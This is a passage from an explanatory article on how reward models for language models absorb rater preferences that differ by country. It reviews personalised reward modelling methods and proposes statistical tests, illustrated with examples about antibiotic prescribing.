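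A separate cut-off for each language would help, but not with text that mixes languages, which people in multilingual countries often write. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside English questions, a language detector labelled 44% of the questions as English. The cut-offs should have let through 50% of the answers, but they let through 75%.

A more relevant test is whether a reward model prefers answers that fit a particular culture. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test for ten cultures, each with its own language. The reward model must pick the one suitable answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The best performer, a language model acting as a judge, averaged 76.5%, and the best conventional reward model averaged 73.0%.

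The team then altered some answers to find out what the scores depended on. In one version they changed the cultural content but kept the culture's name. In others they kept the content but removed the name, changed the language or rephrased the sentences. The best models' scores changed most when the content changed, while weaker models' scores depended more on the name, language and wording. The test doesn't cover medicine, but a similar weakness there could lead a reward model to favour an answer that mentions Kenya over one that follows Kenyan guidelines.

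### A reward model for each country

A developer can train a separate reward model for each country instead of relying on cues. PRISM makes this possible because it links every rating to the rater's profile. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), the 1,500 participants came from many parts of the world, but all spoke English.

Oh and colleagues did this for the seven PRISM countries in their study, which include Chile, Mexico and Israel. They started from two general-purpose reward models, which they call "global": a weaker one from OpenAssistant and a stronger one called Tülu 3. Their method, Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization, first filters the country's data, dropping pairs on which the global model clearly agrees with the country's raters. It then gives less weight to pairs on which the global model strongly disagrees with them, since these may reflect errors or extreme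 opinions. The weight of a pair is

$$w=\min\!\left(1,\;e^{(r_{+}-r_{-})/b}\right)$$

where r₊ is the global model's score for the answer the rater chose, r₋ is its score for the other answer, and the developer sets b. With b at 1, a pair on which the global model prefers the rejected answer by 1.4 points counts a quarter as much as one on which it agrees with the rater.

The table shows the average accuracy across the seven countries:

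| Training on the country's data | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| None (the global model) | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All pairs, equal weight | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| All pairs, weighted | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Filtered and weighted, with tuned settings | 63.4% | 61.8% |
| Filtered only | 46.9% | 39.1% |

Ordinary training on the country's data improved the weaker model by 3.6 points, and the tuned method added another 1.3. The stronger model gained less than half a point in total, and the version that worked best for the weaker model made the stronger one slightly worse. Much of what the weaker model learned may therefore have been general knowledge about good answers, which the stronger model already had.

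The choice of pairs mattered for the weaker model. In a separate comparison, selecting pairs by the global model's disagreement gave 63.7%, while selecting the same number at random gave 60.3%. But the team's published comparison of settings uses the countries' test data, so some of the gain may come from settings that happened to suit those data. The team does not report training on one country's data and testing on another's, which would show whether the improvement was specific to each country. All the data are in English, so they may not represent how people in Chile or Mexico would judge answers in Spanish.

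### Learning to contradict the global model

Oh and colleagues also tested the reward models on only the pairs where the country's raters disagreed with the global model. On these pairs, the weaker model was right 27.4% of the time after ordinary country training and 63.0% after training on filtered data alone. But after the filtered training, its accuracy on all pairs was 46.9%, worse than guessing, so the 63.0% is weak evidence that it had learned what was distinctive about each country.

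Scores on this test need careful interpretation because the test consists of the global model's errors. The global model scores 0% by definition, and a model that reversed all of its choices would score 100% without learning anything about Chile or Israel.

The published figures show that the model trained on filtered data similarly learned to contradict the global model without learning when the country's raters would do so. The global model agreed with the country's raters on 58.6% of all pairs. For overall accuracy to fall to 46.9%, the model trained on filtered data must have agreed with them on only about 35% of those pairs. So it reversed the global model's choice about 65% of the time when the raters agreed with that choice, and about 63% of the time when they disagreed.

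Some disagreements also have little to do with culture. In one of the most extreme examples from PRISM, a reply about slicing a cheesecake turns into computer code partway through. Oh and colleagues warn against treating these pairs as a record of authentic cultural values.

Describing the user to a language model judge takes fewer resources than training a reward model for each country, but it may not help much. In *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), adding PRISM participants' demographic details to the prompt raised a judge's accuracy from 52.0% to 53.0%. *PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such prompting can even make a model match a group's views less closely.

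Dey and colleagues instead trained separate language models for the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy. The training data included people's choices, along with explanations based on personality, values and national culture. The models beat the best existing method at personalised reward modelling by 5.19%. But another language model wrote the explanations from each person's demographic profile, so they may contain that model's stereotypes about the person's country.

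### Inferring a standard from a few choices

A country label assigns the same standard to all of a country's doctors, even though their standards often differ widely. Two methods avoid this by inferring each person's standard from their choices.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced the first, known as VPL. One network takes a few comparisons by the same person and summarises them as a list of numbers, z. A second network uses z to score answers for that person:

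$$\Pr(y\succ y'\mid z)=\sigma\big(r(y,z)-r(y',z)\big)$$

The same answer can therefore get different scores for different people. The training data must record which comparisons came from the same person, but the developer doesn't need to know anyone's country.

The team tested VPL on two simulated users, one who preferred helpful answers and one who preferred honest ones, using only pairs of answers on which they disagreed. With the small language model GPT-2, an ordinary reward model was right 50% of the time and VPL 75%. With four simulated users, the figures were 53% and 61%.

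The second method, which Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) introduced in *PAL*, treats each person as a mixture of a few shared prototypes. In one version, the prototypes are points in a space that also contains the answers. Person i has an ideal point

$$a_i=\sum_k w_{ik}\,p_k$$

and tends to prefer whichever answer is closer to it. Here the p's are the prototypes, and the w's are the person's weights, which add up to 1. With one restrictive and one prescribing prototype, a doctor with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would usually prefer no antibiotic for a cough. As with Freedman's jurors, adding a doctor means estimating only her weights, but more prototypes mean more weights, and so more comparisons.

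When the researchers created disagreement by tinting images to suit two invented groups, PAL predicted the groups' choices 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a model with a single standard. On real people's judgements of text summaries, increasing the number of prototypes from one to five raised accuracy only from 59.3% to 59.7%. Chen and colleagues suspect that such datasets contain little disagreement because their creators gave raters strict instructions and, for the summaries, kept only raters who agreed with them often enough.

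Later tests have been less encouraging. On PRISM, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that VPL was right 58.3% of the time, PAL 56.7%, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model 63.3%. The ordinary model may have benefited from training on the full, unfiltered data. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that even on the data with two simulated users, VPL did no better than guessing when it used either of two newer small language models. The original result may therefore depend on details of the set-up.

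### What these methods would need in medicine

To learn a doctor's practice norm, VPL and PAL would need several comparisons from her, including some between responses on which norms differ. If norms differ on one pair in ten, a doctor who compares eight random pairs has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of seeing none of those pairs, and VPL and PAL then couldn't infer her norm from her choices.

Well-chosen comparisons are far more informative. Suppose restrictive doctors prefer N (no antibiotic) to P (an antibiotic now) nine times in ten, and prescribing doctors do so one time in ten. Two choices of N then multiply the odds that a doctor is restrictive by 81. VPL can select the most informative comparisons, and in simulated robot tasks it reached the same performance with half as many comparisons when it did so. But a doctor's choices about coughs may reveal little about how she treats chest pain, so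 the comparisons would have to cover each area of practice.

A harder problem is that the person using the chatbot is usually a patient. If the reward model inferred the standard from her choices, it would treat a patient who wanted antibiotics like a doctor who prescribes them, and would favour giving them to her. Her choices are a reasonable guide when the decision should depend on her preferences, but they don't show what doctors in her country recommend. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) adapts PAL to new users by predicting their weights from their five most recent posts, which would have the same drawback.

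A developer could instead learn the standards from doctors' comparisons and use the patient's country to choose between them. The chatbot would then need that information after all.

### Should advice depend on the country at all?

*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency* reviews the arguments on both sides. Most multilingual medical tests use translated questions with the original answers, so any difference between languages counts as an error. Such differences often are errors. In one study the paper cites, two language models underestimated the severity of depression when researchers prompted them in Chinese instead of English.

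Yet respectable guidelines also differ between countries. American guidelines for deciding who needs osteoporosis treatment combine bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables. German-speaking countries use a tool that includes bone density, gender, age and about 50 other variables. The review found no study of whether patients are better off when answers are the same in every country or adapted to each one.

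The paper's survey of professionals doesn't settle the question either. American medical respondents favoured adaptation more often than Spanish or German ones, and the difference between the United States and Germany was statistically significant. But each country had only 53 to 60 medical respondents, and Germany was the only country where their opinion differed significantly from an even split. Among anthropologists, at least 75% favoured adaptation in every country.

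The survey's wording also makes the results hard to apply. Respondents could say that a chatbot's answers should be based on scientific knowledge regardless of language, or that they should reflect the medical approaches of the culture associated with the language. A doctor could reject the second option and still want a chatbot to follow the guidelines of the patient's country. The survey didn't separate the content of the advice from how the chatbot communicates it.

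Language models can't replace the doctors in such a survey. The 11 models in the study failed to reproduce the differences between countries, and they favoured consistency more than the doctors did. With English prompts, they chose it 84% of the time on average, compared with 54% of the medical respondents. The models chose it most often when prompted in English and least often in German, whereas German doctors chose it more often than American doctors.

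A chatbot can adapt some parts of an answer to the user's country and keep others the same. Emergency numbers, available drugs and laws vary by country, so advice that ignores them will be wrong for many users. Evidence about whether an antibiotic shortens an ordinary cough doesn't need to change from country to country. Practice norms are harder to classify because some reflect local conditions and others are only habits. A reward model trained only on doctors from the heaviest-prescribing network in the European cough study would probably learn to favor answers that recommend antibiotics, despite the study's evidence that they made little difference to recovery. Because most of its raters would agree, the developer would see little reason in the training data to question the advice.

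## How can a developer find out which standard a reward model has learned?

A developer can learn little from overall accuracy about whose standard a reward model follows. Suppose two countries' norms differ on one pair of answers in ten, and a reward model agrees with the more restrictive country on all of those pairs and with both countries on 70% of the rest. It will match the restrictive country's doctors 73% of the time and the other country's doctors 63% of the time. If the two groups of doctors are the same size, the developer sees an overall accuracy of 68%, which doesn't show that the model favors the restrictive country's standard.

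A better test focuses on pairs of responses that raters from different countries rank differently. Nobody seems to have published such a test with clinicians, but most of the components needed for one already exist.

### Collecting comparable judgements

The developer has to record where each rater practises, where she trained and what her specialty is. The countries of training and practice need separate entries, because ratings from doctors who trained in one country and work in another can show which matters more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that developers often can't observe who the raters are. Missing details are hard to reconstruct. Borgohain and Mariathas, for example, had to infer each HealthBench physician's specialty from the cases she had marked. They found no effect of judging within one's own specialty, but the inferred specialty covered only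 about 42% of a typical physician's cases, so they could easily have missed an effect.

Doctors from every country then judge the same prompts and answers, so differences in their votes can't come from differences in the material. The prompts should also specify which tests and drugs are available. Otherwise the doctors may disagree about the facts rather than the professional standard.

The answers in a pair should differ in their advice but match in length, format and tone. Otherwise, a reward model might prefer P, the answer that recommends an immediate antibiotic, only because it is longer. Writing each piece of advice in several ways helps to average out such preferences.

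### Finding the contested pairs

A good way to find contested pairs is to choose cases on which published guidelines differ. The text of the answers is less useful. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which HealthBench cases would divide physicians. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, a model using features such as length and wording scored 0.58, and models using numerical representations of the text's meaning scored just under 0.5.

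Earlier votes can also identify contested pairs, but some pairs will look contested only by chance. If 20 doctors from each of two countries judge 1,000 pairs, and every doctor is equally likely to choose either answer, about 80 pairs will still show a gap of at least 30 percentage points between the countries. The developer can avoid this problem by using half the doctors to choose the pairs and the other half to measure the gap.

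The test also needs control pairs on which all the countries agree, and some prompts with a compromise answer, such as D (delayed prescription). If the test compares only N (no antibiotic) and P, a reward model that favours compromises can look the same as one that follows the majority.

### Comparing scores with votes and guidelines

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) compared seven open reward models with the opinions of different demographic groups. Each model scored every possible answer to a survey question. Yang converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the percentage of each group that chose each answer. On the PRISM data, similarity to the participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across the models, where 1 is a perfect match. On US opinion polls, ranking the groups by how closely each model matched them tended to give a similar order across models,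 with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

Similarity can be misleading when members of the same group disagree. Suppose 55% of one country's doctors and 45% of another's prefer N to P. On Yang's measure for ordered answers, a reward model that scores N and P equally has a similarity of 0.95 to both countries. A model that gives N a 98% chance of beating P has a similarity of only 0.57 to the country where most doctors prefer N. The developer should therefore check separately which answer the model scores higher and by how much.

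If a reward model ordered the answers in 40 contested pairs at random, there would be only about a 4% chance of it agreeing with a given country on at least 27 pairs or on at most 13. Agreement on 27 pairs is therefore reasonable evidence that the model leans towards that country's standard. Forty rewordings of one cough question would be weaker evidence, because the model would probably score them alike.

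The developer should also compare the reward model's scores with national guidelines, since doctors don't always follow them. If the model agrees with a country's guidelines where that country's doctors voted the other way, it may have learned the standard from medical texts rather than from the doctors, because reward models usually start out as language models already trained on such texts.

### Changing the stated country

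A swap test shows whether the reward model adapts to the user's country. The developer changes only the stated country, for example from "I live in country A" to "I live in country B", and calculates

$$\Delta=\big[r(N)-r(P)\big]_A-\big[r(N)-r(P)\big]_B$$

If A is the restrictive country and B the prescribing one, a positive Δ means the score gap moves towards the local norm. The order of N and P may not change, so the developer should check that too. The answers must not name either country, or the model might favour an answer just for repeating the country in the question.

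As a control, a developer can swap the stated country for another that shares the same norm, which shows how much the scores change for irrelevant reasons. A second control, using questions about emergency numbers, shows whether the model can use the stated country at all.

Yang tried something similar by adding a description of a demographic group to the prompt in three ways. The descriptions had very small effects (0.06 to 0.15 on a standard scale) and did not reliably bring the scores closer to the group's opinions. Yang collected most of the data in 2024 from fairly small models, so newer models may respond more to such descriptions.

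### Changing the mix of raters

A developer with access to the training data can also refit the reward model with different shares of raters from each country, keeping the prompts and the total number of judgements the same. Consider the cough pool, where the restrictive country's doctors rank N > D > P and the delaying country's rank D > P > N. The share of restrictive doctors at which N overtakes D depends on how training combines the judgements:

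| What the reward model learns from | N overtakes D when restrictive doctors exceed |
|---|---|
| The whole pool's majority vote on each pair | 50% |
| Pooled comparisons | 67% |
| Average scores, if restrictive doctors put N 1 point above D and the others put D 5 points above N | 83% |
| Average scores, if restrictive doctors put N 6 points above D and the others put D 2 points above N | 25% |

Refitting the reward model with several different shares of raters from each country shows which rule the training follows. The developer should train more than one model at each share, because random variation in training can also reorder responses with close scores.

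Together, the tests would show these patterns:

| Standard learned | Contested pairs | Prompts with a compromise answer | After swapping the stated country | After changing the countries' shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's | The larger group's choice scores higher | The majority's first choice wins | Same order | The order changes when another group becomes the majority |
| Compromise | With only N and P, the larger group's choice may still win | The compromise wins, even if most raters prefer another answer | Same order | The compromise keeps winning until one group is well above half |
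| Indifference | Scores are nearly equal | Depends on how each group ranks the compromise | Scores stay nearly equal | A gap opens as one group grows |
| Follows cues | The order matches the country in the prompt | The local favourite wins | The order changes to match the new country | Little change if the prompt names the country |

To recognise indifference, the developer has to look at the gap on each pair, because a model that strongly favours N on half the pairs and P on the other half also has an average gap near zero. One reward model may also show different patterns in different areas of medicine, such as adapting emergency numbers to the user's country while applying the majority's norm on antibiotics.

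### A variance model with a term for norms

If the doctors score each answer, the developer can estimate how much of the variation comes from national norms by fitting

$$y_{ij}=\mu+C_{c}+R_i+K_j+(CK)_{cj}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here y is the score that rater i, from country c, gives to case j, which is one answer to one prompt. μ is the overall average, C is the country's general strictness or leniency, R is the rater's own, and K is how highly the raters as a whole score the answer. CK, the country-by-case term, is how far the scores from a country's doctors differ from what the other terms predict for that answer. ε is the remainder, which includes personal norms and slips.

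These examples show why the country-by-case term captures differences in norms:

| Difference between countries | A's scores for N and P | B's scores for N and P | Term that captures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness | 9 and 2 | 7 and 0 | Country |
| Norms | 9 and 2 | 2 and 9 | Country-by-case |
| Use of the scale | 9 and 1 | 6 and 4 | Country-by-case |

In the second row, both countries and both answers average 5.5. The country and case terms are therefore zero, and the country-by-case term accounts for the whole difference. The HealthBench analysis had no such term, so any differences of this kind mostly ended up in its residual. The r² measure is similarly limited because it combines all hidden context in one figure. The third row shows that the country-by-case term can be large even when both countries prefer N, so the developer also has to check whether the countries rank the answers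 differently.

The developer can then use the estimates to help identify the reward model's standard. Among answers of similar overall quality, the developer can check whether the model gives higher scores to those that country A's doctors rate unusually highly. If so, the model leans towards A's norms.

The same approach works for comparisons if each case is a pair of answers and y records which one the rater chose. Strictness then drops out, and the country-by-case term measures how the choices of a country's raters on that pair differ from those of the whole pool.

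### How many raters and pairs?

Detecting a small difference on one pair takes many doctors. Suppose 55% of one country's doctors and 45% of another's prefer N to P. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs this many doctors from each country:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.55\times0.45+0.45\times0.55)}{(0.55-0.45)^2}\approx 390$$

The number falls to about 95 per country for a 60–40 difference and 21 for a 70–30 difference.

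Most HealthBench cases have only two graders. Even if 90% of one country's physicians and 10% of another's would mark a criterion as met, a single disagreement would reveal little, because two physicians from different countries would disagree 82% of the time and two from the same country 18% of the time. The dataset has about 1,800 judgements for each of its 34 criteria, so researchers who knew the physicians' countries could learn more by grouping cases by criterion.

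Pooling many pairs reduces the number of doctors needed. For each pair, the developer predicts in advance which answer country A will favour, then measures how often each country's doctors choose it. Without these predictions, opposite differences on different pairs could cancel out. If every doctor judges m pairs, the number needed per country is about

$$390\times\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}$$

where ρ is the correlation between one doctor's choices on different pairs, after allowing for her country. With 40 pairs and a correlation of 0.05, the developer needs about 29 doctors per country. Adding pairs can't reduce this below about 20, because each doctor's personal habits affect all her answers. OpenAI's pool averages only about four physicians per country, so most countries in it would have too few for this test.

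The calculation applies to the average difference on the chosen pairs. To draw conclusions about a whole area of practice, the developer also needs pairs from many clinical situations.

### When one comparison per rater is not enough

A developer can use records of raters' countries to identify opposing camps only if the camps follow national lines. If they don't, or if the data are anonymous, a 50–50 vote could mean that two camps firmly disagree or that nobody has a preference.

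Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that one comparison per rater can't distinguish these cases, however many raters there are. They assume that each rater scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. If half the raters have weights β and the other half have exactly opposite weights, −β, the share who choose the first answer in any pair is

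$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\beta\cdot d)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-\beta\cdot d)=\tfrac12$$

where d is the difference between the answers' features. A pool of indifferent raters would produce the same votes.

A second comparison from each rater can distinguish indifferent raters from raters split into two camps. Suppose each doctor chooses between giving and withholding antibiotics for a cough, and then for an earache. If all the doctors are indifferent, each doctor's two choices match half the time. If one camp favors giving antibiotics and the other favors withholding them, and doctors follow their camp's norm 90% of the time in each case, the choices match 82% of the time.

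*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the full distribution of preferences in the pool. The proof assumes that scores are weighted sums of known features and that all raters' preferences are equally strong overall. It also assumes that the developer can find pairs of answers that differ in any chosen combination of features. Under these conditions, one comparison per rater identifies the pool's average preference but not how widely raters differ. In the earlier examples where comparisons failed to identify the average, some raters had stronger preferences than others.

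Under slightly stronger conditions, Ge and colleagues show that a single question about whether the rater strongly prefers one answer can replace the two comparisons. Many preference datasets already record this. These results assume unlimited data, and a real test would still need many raters.

### Asking the same question twice

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, analyse what a developer can learn by giving the same rater the same pair twice. If a rater's slips on the two occasions are independent, then

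$$D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}}=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

D_different is how often two raters disagree, D_same is how often one rater contradicts herself when asked the same question twice, and τ measures lasting disagreement. With two equal camps whose members choose their camp's favourite 90% of the time, different raters disagree 50% of the time and a rater contradicts herself 18% of the time, so τ is 0.64. If everyone is guessing, both rates are 50% and τ is zero. A rater may remember her first choice and repeat it, which would make her preference look firmer than it is. Waiting several weeks before asking again would make this less likely.

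The developer has to let some raters declare a tie or abstain to find out how many would rather not choose, perhaps because both answers seem acceptable. Repeating questions can't reveal this. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues needed both repeated questions and the option to abstain to distinguish random error, lasting disagreement and reluctance to choose. Each simulated question had 512 single judgements, up to 64 repeated ones and up to 64 with the option to abstain.

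The mathematical guarantees require far more data. With the margins used in the simulations, a 95% guarantee of the right diagnosis for one question takes about 36,000 single judgements and 9,100 repeated ones. These worst-case figures probably overstate what a developer would need, but they are another reason to pool many pairs.

### Best-of-three questions

Asking raters to choose the best of three answers can also show differences between rater pools that pairwise comparisons don't show. In two earlier examples, the doctors in each pool split 50–50 on every pair. If they chose the best of all three answers, nobody in the first pool would choose D, because it was everyone's second choice, but half of the second pool would, because it was their first choice.

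Chidambaram and colleagues show that a developer can identify the distribution of weights in the pool by having each rater choose the best of three answers just once. This works only if the answers vary enough in their features and the raters' preferences are unrelated to which answers they see. A developer who gave each country's doctors different questions could break the second condition.

A test of best-of-three questions used simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice, and the method trained a separate language model for each type of user it found. For the two opposed personalities, the best-matching model was right 58% of the time when users chose the best of three options, compared with 52% and 55% when they chose between two. For the third personality, accuracy fell slightly, from 65% to 63%. Training on the users' true types gave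 71–77% accuracy, so best-of-three questions recovered only part of the missing information.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which raters' values for the answers follow a joint normal distribution. A developer can learn from best-of-three choices, but not from pairwise comparisons, whether raters who value one answer highly also value another. The paper shows why this matters with a classic puzzle about buses, which can be adapted to the cough example. Suppose half the doctors prefer N and half prefer P, and the developer offers N in two equally good wordings alongside P. The usual formula gives all three answers the same score and predicts that two-thirds of the doctors will choose a version of N, but only half will.

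### Response times

A developer can also record how long a rater takes to make each choice. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence for each option until it reaches a threshold. People with stronger preferences reach the threshold sooner.

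In the earlier pool, 10% of the doctors strongly prefer P (by a gap of 6) and 90% slightly prefer N (by 0.22), so P wins half the comparisons. Under the drift-diffusion model, the doctors who strongly prefer P decide about three times as fast on average, so quick choices would favour P. If both groups' preferences were reversed, the vote would still be 50–50, but quick choices would favour N.

The method weights each choice by a value based on its response time. Echenique and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this recovers the pool's average preference even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. They tested it on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The ordinary method's estimate already had a similarity of about 0.993 to the average of the participants' individual preferences, where 1 is perfect, so there was little room for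 improvement. Weighting raised it to about 0.998.

The proof assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before they decide. Doctors in different countries may differ in caution, or read more slowly in a second language, and either could make their preferences look weaker than they are. Judging two long medical answers also takes much more reading than choosing between two sums of money. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, so nobody can yet check how well the method works on them.
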